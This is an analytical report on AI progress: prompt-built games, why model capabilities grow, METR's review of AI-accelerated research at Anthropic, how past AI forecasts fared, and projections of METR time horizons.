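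These models are well suited to making prototypes. A designer makes a prototype to find out whether an idea is fun, then usually throws the code away, so it doesn't matter much if the game runs only in a browser or has an ugly menu. *Dragon Quest's creator made a game with AI in 30 minutes* (Dean, 2026) describes such an experiment by Yuji Horii, one of Japan's best-known game designers. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's raccoon game cost $23.28 to build. At that price, a studio could try ten ideas for about $230, less than most programmers earn in a day.

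Independent makers mostly use prompt-built games as experiments to share online. Axios describes AI investor Matt Shumer's website, where visitors can play many such games, and his prompting routine, the "Gauntlet Loop". Some of the games have joke titles such as "Claude of Duty". They are good publicity for their makers and the model, but few studios could sell a game that copies a famous one so openly.

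Large commercial games are also far bigger, and hundreds of people may work on one for years. A team of 200 working for four years would put in about 1.4 million hours, if each person works 1,800 hours a year. Agents don't need a time horizon nearly that long, since a team can split much of the work into smaller jobs. But the parts have to fit together. A new weapon can make an old level too easy, and a change to the way characters move can break hundreds of animations. Such interactions also caused most of the failures in *GameSWE*.

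Fixing and updating a game after its release can cost millions of dollars, according to Axios. The closest tests of this work are benchmarks in which agents change existing projects. The best agents succeeded at 69.0% of the tasks in GameSWE and 53.8% in GameDevBench. At those rates, roughly 30 to 45 of every 100 such changes would need another attempt or a person's help. Errors also matter more once people have paid, since a faulty update can delete saved games or stop the game from starting on some computers. Someone who vibe coded the game has never read its code and has to rely on the model to find the fault.

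Axios also wrote that current models could really only remake existing games. That claim was too strong even for August's models, and it is even less accurate for Opus 5.5, given *Tree Appreciator* and Salge's game about a stranded alien. A game for sale has to meet a higher standard, however, because people compare it with everything else they could buy, and the players in *AAAWorld* still rated the best models' games clearly below commercial ones. As these models spread, it will also be harder to charge for a game that anyone could make overnight, so small studios will depend even more on ideas and designs that others don't have.

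## Why capability has risen between model generations

A new model generation usually changes several things at once, including the size of the training run, the training methods and how long the model works on an answer. Developers publish little about these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of a gain comes from each. Researchers understand the mechanisms fairly well, though, and can use some of them to predict which parts of a game should improve first.

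### Training compute and better methods

Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. With more of it, a developer can train a larger network or use more text and code, and either improves the accuracy of the network's predictions. In a long game program, better predictions might mean that line 900 still correctly uses the variables defined on line 40.

Better methods get the same result from less calculation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two in one quantity:

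effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier.

Effective compute is training compute times an efficiency multiplier. If a new training method halves the computation a model needs, the multiplier doubles, and the developer gains as much as from doubling the training compute. If training compute triples in a year and the multiplier doubles, effective compute grows sixfold.

The data centres where companies can train large models have grown quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Companies also use these sites to run finished models for customers, so the compute in a single training run may have grown at a different rate.

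### Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks

Learning to continue existing text teaches a model what code usually looks like, but doesn't directly reward code that works. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, gets a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results software can check automatically, quickly and clearly. For code, a common version has five steps:

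1. The model makes several attempts at a task, say eight. They differ because its choice of tokens is partly random.
2. Software runs each program against a set of tests.
3. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt.
5. It adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the tokens in above-average attempts become slightly more likely, and those in below-average attempts slightly less likely.

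If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Nobody has to supply a correct solution, so the model can learn approaches that were rare in the text it trained on.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every attempt's score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from that task. The table shows how often a group contains both passes and failures.

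| Chance that one attempt passes | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Developers need tasks that the current model sometimes solves, so they have to keep replacing them with harder ones as the model improves. A better model can learn from tasks that its predecessor almost never solved, which helps explain why gains continue from one generation to the next.

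Long tasks are harder to learn from because one reward covers the whole attempt. If an agent makes 1,000 model calls and the finished game doesn't start, a reward of 0 doesn't show which call caused the fault. The only way to find out is to compare many attempts, and each one takes a lot of compute.

Models have improved a lot on some tasks of this kind. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make training code run faster and is scored on the speedup. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because other parts of the training will have changed too.

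### More computation per answer

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can calculate more by writing more tokens before it answers. For the asteroids game, a reasoning model might work out a bullet's position over several frames, find that the bullet would jump over a small rock, and correct the collision test before writing the program. Epoch AI has found that models' responses to benchmark questions are getting longer.

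The effects of longer reasoning and reinforcement learning are hard to separate. When a long line of reasoning leads to code that passes the tests, reinforcement learning makes such reasoning more likely, so models learn to use the extra tokens well. Together, the two probably explain most of the jump in Epoch AI's index when reasoning models appeared.

### Agents that test their own work

An agent that runs its program can fix faults it would otherwise leave in. Suppose a game has 20 features and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 work is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the agent then tests the game and repairs 80% of the faults, each feature works 99% of the time, and the chance that all 20 work rises to 82%. A second round that repairs 80% of the remaining faults raises it to 96%. The calculation assumes that faults are independent and repairs cause no new ones, but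 it shows why Huang and colleagues saw such large gains when agents could run and play their games.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at first copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into their editors, while today's agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added was steady from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic reports that it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

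Self-testing also depends on what the agent can perceive. A model that handles images converts a screenshot into tokens and processes them with the code, so it can notice that a raccoon is missing from a phone screen even when the program reports no error. That is probably why agents in GameDevBench did better when they could see the project. There is much less evidence about sound because most tests of game building use screenshots or silent video.

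### Why enjoyable games came later

Crashes and broken rules give a clear training signal because software can detect many of them in seconds. The signal for fun is weak because a person has to play for several minutes to judge it, and the next player may disagree.

*AAAWorld* suggests that using automatic checks instead of players would teach a model little about fun. If a model makes ten games and training favours the one players rate highest, that game's rating will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If training uses another score to pick the game, the expected gain in players' ratings is roughly 1.5 standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between that score and players' ratings.

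| What picks the best of ten games | Correlation with players' ratings | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Players' ratings | 1 | 1.5 |
| AI reviewer trained on players' ratings | 0.383 | 0.6 |
| Checklist, all working games | 0.174 | 0.3 |
| Checklist, only games scoring at least 80 | 0.025 | 0.04 |

These figures are approximate, because *AAAWorld* gives rank correlations across games made for many different prompts, but they suggest that automatic checks help a lot when many games are broken and hardly at all once most work. If so, we would expect models to make working games before they make enjoyable ones.

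That is roughly what happened. Many of the games from the summer of 2026 worked but were dull, and Willison began to enjoy his in October. But the order alone is weak evidence for this explanation. A game that doesn't start can't be fun, so almost any explanation would predict it.

The ratings of working games are a better test of this explanation, and they fit it less well. Players rated GPT-6 Astra's working games far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although nearly all of Sol's games already started. Such a large gain would be surprising if models learned only from crashes and broken rules. Skills from verifiable tasks may carry over to design, or OpenAI may also have trained Astra on people's preferences.

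There is also evidence of fast progress on vaguely described work. On Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But someone can often check whether code works even when the request for it was vague, while a game can work perfectly and still be dull.

Two findings would count strongly against the explanation. One would be that a developer used no human ratings in training, yet its models' working games became more enjoyable as quickly as their scores on verifiable tasks rose. The other would be that players equally enjoyed the games made by two copies of a model, one trained on automatic checks and the other on players' ratings. The revision experiment in *AAAWorld* is some evidence for the explanation, since revising games in response to players' comments raised their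 ratings and revising them in response to automatic reports lowered them, but the experiment changed the games and not the model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI systems now also help develop their successors. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can help at each stage. Better models could then find further improvements, and many copies could work in parallel if there are enough chips.

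The most detailed outside evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to review its data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the review. A team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

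METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
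| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

METR adds that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. That range is a judgement and wasn't calculated from the scores. The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Most of the other ways of analysing the scores also fit the data about equally well.

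Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased internal models made a lasting change more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. However, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

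METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic is now improving its models at twice the old rate, the 80% applies only to the increase, so without AI's help the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one.

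The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

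A twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a twofold gain overall. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, sets out the reasoning. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. If compute used to supply a share s of the growth in effective compute, methods must now improve faster by a factor of

(2 − s) / (1 − s).

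This gives 2.5 if the share was a third and 3 if it was half. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of new methods with the same chips takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests the gain needed today may be about tenfold.

This is close to what the staff said, but the agreement depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour had twice the weight of experiments, the required gain would be 3^1.5, or about fivefold, before allowing for harder ideas.

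Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could say where the redactions mattered, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

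Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. It adds that one METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, and that a confidential version of the same report gave a central estimate slightly under 2. This somewhat supports METR's conclusion, though both rely on Anthropic's data.

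### Which causes can continue

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

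Money may become a limit before chips do. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June projection that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep spending at that rate. Fast-growing revenue at the AI companies makes this easier. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026.

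Reinforcement learning has been cheap to expand because it started as a small part of training. If it takes 1% of a training budget, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only 9%. If it takes half the budget, the same increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as high. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling shows no slowdown yet. Developers also need a steady supply of harder tasks with reliable tests, which take longer to make as models improve.

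Agents can keep using more computation per answer and more rounds of self-testing as long as users will pay and wait, but the benefits shrink. In the example with 20 features, the first round of repairs raised the chance of a faultless game by 46 percentage points and the second raised it by 14. More rounds won't fix faults that the agent can't detect. Better handling of video and sound would help it detect some of these, such as jerky movement or a harsh sound effect.

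METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. Chan and colleagues consider at least some speed-up from AI's contribution to research plausible, but note that shortages of computing power and difficulty fitting AI into existing work could dampen it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

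For games, the scarcest resource may be players' time. Faster chips let a company run more automatic tests in an hour, but a person still needs an hour to find out whether a game stays fun for an hour. Developers could make better use of players' time by training AI reviewers on players' ratings, but the reviewer in *AAAWorld* didn't rank games well enough to replace players.

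## How earlier short-range forecasts turned out

Since 2021, forecasters have predicted how well AI models would do on particular tests a year or two later, and many of the target dates have now passed. The forecasts below cover mathematics, coding and time horizons, but not building games. They show how well people can predict regularly measured quantities.

### Remembered forecasts and complete records

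The forecasts people remember are a selected sample. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* forecast the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* sums up the outcome as "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. For example, Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

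It was an impressive forecast, but many people write about the future of AI, and some will do well by luck. If 1,000 people each make five predictions that have a 30% chance of coming true, about two of them will get all five right. Those two will probably become better known than the rest.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them all a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. But the 48% hit rate is hard to interpret, because a forecaster can raise it by making safer predictions. Numerical forecasts are more informative, because we can see how far off they were and in which direction.

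### Benchmark scores

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, organised a forecasting tournament on benchmark scores. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results. Forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and it scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They were within four percentage points on two tests of image and video recognition. The MATH result came out on the last day that counted, so the size of that error depended heavily on when one model's result was released.

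Forecasters did much better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best scores would be at the end of that year. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
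| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software projects | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected a gain of 16 points and models gained 9. That forecast looks fairly close only because the starting score was already high. On Cybench, respondents expected a gain of 27 points and models gained 47.

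Respondents' reasons help explain these two errors. Many thought developers would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Some who forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified correctly pointed out that developers were working hard to raise their scores on it, but progress was still slower than these respondents expected.

These respondents were unusually optimistic about AI progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half also gave higher benchmark forecasts, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two halves.

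### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027, with many numbers that readers can check. It describes AI systems that automate coding and then AI research, and become far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for such systems, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

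In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

This figure depends on how the group combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group combined whole categories instead, so that computing power wouldn't dominate the result.

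The clearest miss was on SWE-benchVerified. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 74.5%. The share of the predicted gain that models achieved depends on the starting score. The AI Futures Project started from 72%, so models gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. A commenter on tdo's page put the best score at the scenario's release at about 64%, which would mean models made about half of the predicted gain.

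The time-horizon prediction is harder to grade, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. On that graph, the 80% horizon reached four hours at the end of 2025. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, was 63 minutes. The AI Futures Project calculated that progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve and 1.04 times the pace of the curve its model should have produced. Readers in 2025 saw only the faulty curve, and that forecast was much too high.

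In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall pace to between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of this increase may come from leaving out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The update also reports a clear failure, since China's government had not merged the country's AI projects in mid-2026, as the scenario predicted it would.

The latest revision was much larger and followed METR's report on Anthropic, which implied that AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that even their most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. By their calculation, AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody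 deliberately slows development.

Time horizons, however, are far behind the scenario. In February, the AI Futures Project wrote that a central version of its original model implied an 80% horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. The best public models in METR's November report had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, which probably means about five hours at 80%. The 80% horizon would have had to double every month and a half to get from 63 minutes in February to 120 hours by December.

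The same forecast had looked accurate at the start of the year, with its pace of 1.04, because the predicted curve gets steeper over time. A forecast of accelerating growth can match the data for months before it differs much from a forecast of steady growth.

So by November the scenario was too slow on one measure and much too fast on another. Neither comparison is very reliable, because one depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration is due to AI and the other on converting a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon. But only an enormous error in the conversion could close the gap between 5 hours and 120 hours.

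### Greenblatt's review of 2025

Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that training with much more reinforcement learning might produce very fast progress, with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. Progress was about 50% faster than the long-term trend, but there were no very large jumps. He added that a single jump with o3 might explain the faster pace.

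Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes on one set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. Doubling from there every 170 days would put the best horizon at about 5.5 hours in November 2025 and 7.5 hours in February 2026. METR estimated 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

The forecast was very accurate for three months and then probably too low. The uncertainty for Opus 4.6 is so large that 7.5 hours is still possible, but METR's later doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, also suggests that Greenblatt underestimated the growth. Part of the error may come from the older tasks he had to rely on, which showed slower growth than Time Horizon 1.1.

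### Guessing a horizon before METR published it

METR takes some time to test a new model, so people try to guess the result. One forum post from February 2026 estimated the horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex soon after their release. The author put ten benchmarks on a common scale, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, then fitted a line relating ability on this scale to the logarithm of the horizon for eight models METR had already measured. The author used this line to estimate the new models' horizons.

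The author's followers on Twitter had guessed an average of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6. The calculation gave a much higher figure, mainly because of one excellent score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The author suspected that Anthropic had published only its most flattering results, and lowered the estimate to 8.7 hours. METR first measured 14.5 hours, and later corrected this to about 12.

In this case, the adjustment seems to have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. That doesn't make the original calculation reliable, because it depended heavily on which scores developers had chosen to publish. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro later that month, its scores changed the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks so much that GPT-5.3 Codex moved ahead of Opus 4.6.

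### Cotra's two forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up.

Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Of the 19 longest software tasks, each of which would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. It seemed implausible to Cotra that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess for the task length at which they would fail half the time was more than 100 hours.

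METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November is much closer to the first forecast. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had introduced new, harder tasks, while Cotra was thinking of tasks like the old ones. The human times are also uncertain, but even the largest error that ErnestScribbler considered would leave the horizon well below 100 hours. One surprising model with a very uncertain horizon was probably too little evidence for a fourfold revision.

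### The forecast that growth would slow

The February 2026 forum post predicted that growth would slow as reinforcement learning became more expensive. Its author estimated from METR's data that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing 10.8-fold a year (2^(12/3.5)). The author's best guess was that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027 and return growth to METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year.

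METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling means 10.1-fold growth in a year, so the rate had hardly changed.

But an average rate can hide a recent slowdown. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for 18 months and then every seven months for six months, they would double 18/3.5 + 6/7 = 6 times in two years, or once every four months on average. METR's measurements are too noisy to reliably distinguish four months from 3.6.

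Comparing the horizons directly gives more support to the slowdown. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. The table shows what the horizon would be a year later under three growth paths.

| Growth from November 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.5 months | 57 hours |
| Slows steadily from 3.5 to 7 months per doubling | 32 hours |
| Doubles every 7 months | 17.5 hours |

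METR's figure of 27 hours is closest to the path on which growth slows, but this comparison mixes two sets of tasks, so METR's own growth rate deserves more weight. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show a slowdown either, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend in November.

The forecast of a slowdown in 2026 was therefore probably wrong. The author also said the slowdown might come in 2027, and the argument about reinforcement learning could still be right.

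### Forecasts of real-world effects

The people who took the 2025 survey made less accurate forecasts about money and public opinion than about benchmarks. The table also includes two predictions from *AI 2027*. Annualised revenue is a company's current revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 (survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
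| Annualised revenue of the leading AI company at the end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when the leading AI company is worth $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem (survey) | 2% | 0.625% |

An outdated starting figure explains only part of the survey's error on revenue. The survey gave the current total as $4.7 billion, but the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the result, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

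Even people who expected very fast technical progress underestimated how much customers would pay, which doesn't fit the common view that forecasters overestimate AI's practical effects. But they overestimated public concern, which was also the biggest error in *AI 2027*, according to the August update. The update says that AI seems much more prominent than a year ago, even though the survey chosen to measure this shows no change. When forecasters choose a measure in advance, its result should count for more than their later impressions.

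Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The ratings depend partly on OpenAI's decisions, so these forecasts are a less direct test of how well people predict capability.

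Forecasts of AI's effect on the speed of research have been especially hard to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make progress on software for AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February 2026, its authors judged that actual progress was well behind this forecast. One of them explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the low grade came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. By November, they had reached the opposite conclusion because of METR's report on Anthropic. Such a large reversal within nine months suggests that nobody could measure the speedup well enough to grade the prediction.

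### Which way the errors go

Forecasters in 2021 clearly underestimated language models. Since 2025, forecasts have been too high for SWE-bench Verified and for the horizons in *AI 2027*, but too low for Cybench, OSWorld, Opus 4.6 and revenue. Adding a fixed amount to every forecast would therefore not have improved them all.

Several forecasters changed their views sharply after individual model releases. After GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. He raised it to just under 30% in spring 2026, after Opus 4.5 and 4.6. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked with the *AI 2027* team, says the team's expected dates for superhuman coding moved later during 2025, and two of them moved earlier in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date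 for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, and the spring revisions moved toward the growth rate METR later reported. But new models come out every few months and measurements of their time horizons are noisy, so a forecaster who reacts strongly to each result will often have to reverse the change.

Forecasters have also been wrong about which skills would improve. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt discusses software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but by March 2026 he thought the factor was about 20, and possibly more than 100.

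Greenblatt had considered that developers can easily train models on such tasks, but had overlooked that an agent can also test and repair its own work on them. A bad decision then delays the project without ruining it, so the agent can continue for the equivalent of months of human work. He found that the same agents still had poor judgement, which was improving much more slowly.

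## What a measured rate implies for the next year

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR put the 50% time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, the horizon a year later will be

27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 272 hours,

or almost seven working weeks. If growth returns to METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will be 27 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 89 hours, a little over two working weeks.

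### Errors in the starting point and in the rate

An error in the starting figure shifts the whole forecast by a fixed time. If the true horizon today is 12 hours instead of 27, and it doubles every 3.6 months, models will reach any later mark about four months later than forecast. An error in the rate grows the further ahead we forecast. After three months, the two rates give 48 and 36 hours, a difference too small for current tests to detect. After one year the faster forecast is three times the slower one, and after two years more than nine times.

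*METR Time Horizons*, the forum post from early 2026, projected that if horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months of work. Applying the same rate to a new starting point, 27 hours in November 2026, gives about 530 hours in February 2028, or roughly three months of work, about half the post's projection.

The definition of a week can also change a forecast date. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers written when Opus 4.6 held the record at 12 hours, assumed a doubling time of seven months. It forecast that models would manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. Those dates fit a week of 168 hours, counting nights and weekends. With a 40-hour working week, the same calculation gives early 2027 for week-long tasks.

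### Asking for 80% success

A model that fails half the time is of limited use to someone who can't easily check its work. With β from METR's formula, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is

h₈₀ = h₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β).

For GPT-5, this was 18% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, it was about 10%, or roughly 70 minutes compared with 12 hours. The table applies both percentages to the forecasts for November 2027.

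| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success, GPT-5's proportion | 80% success, Opus 4.6's proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 272 hours | 50 hours | 26 hours |
| 7 months | 89 hours | 16 hours | 9 hours |

The highest forecast is about 30 times the lowest, although all six start from the same measurement. At the faster rate, models reach a given task length with 80% success 9 to 12 months after they reach it with 50% success. At the slower rate, the delay is about 18 to 24 months.

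The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is uncertain because it depends on a few surprising failures. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the fitted curve steeper, so the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

The 50% and 80% horizons may also grow at different rates. METR expects them to follow similar trends, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* thought that growth at 80% had slowed after o3, while growth at 50% had not.

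### Three curves through the same point

A doubling time is useful for forecasting only if growth keeps the same shape. There are three main possibilities:

- In steady exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long.
- In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.
- An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off.

The usual formula for an S-curve is

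h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k sets the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. The table shows an example of each shape. All three pass through 27 hours now, and the S-curve's early doubling time is 3.6 months.

| Curve | 12 months ago | Now | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off at 100 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 54 | 79 |
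| Doubles every 3.6 months | 2.7 | 27 | 86 | 272 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 4.1 | 27 | 90 | 389 |

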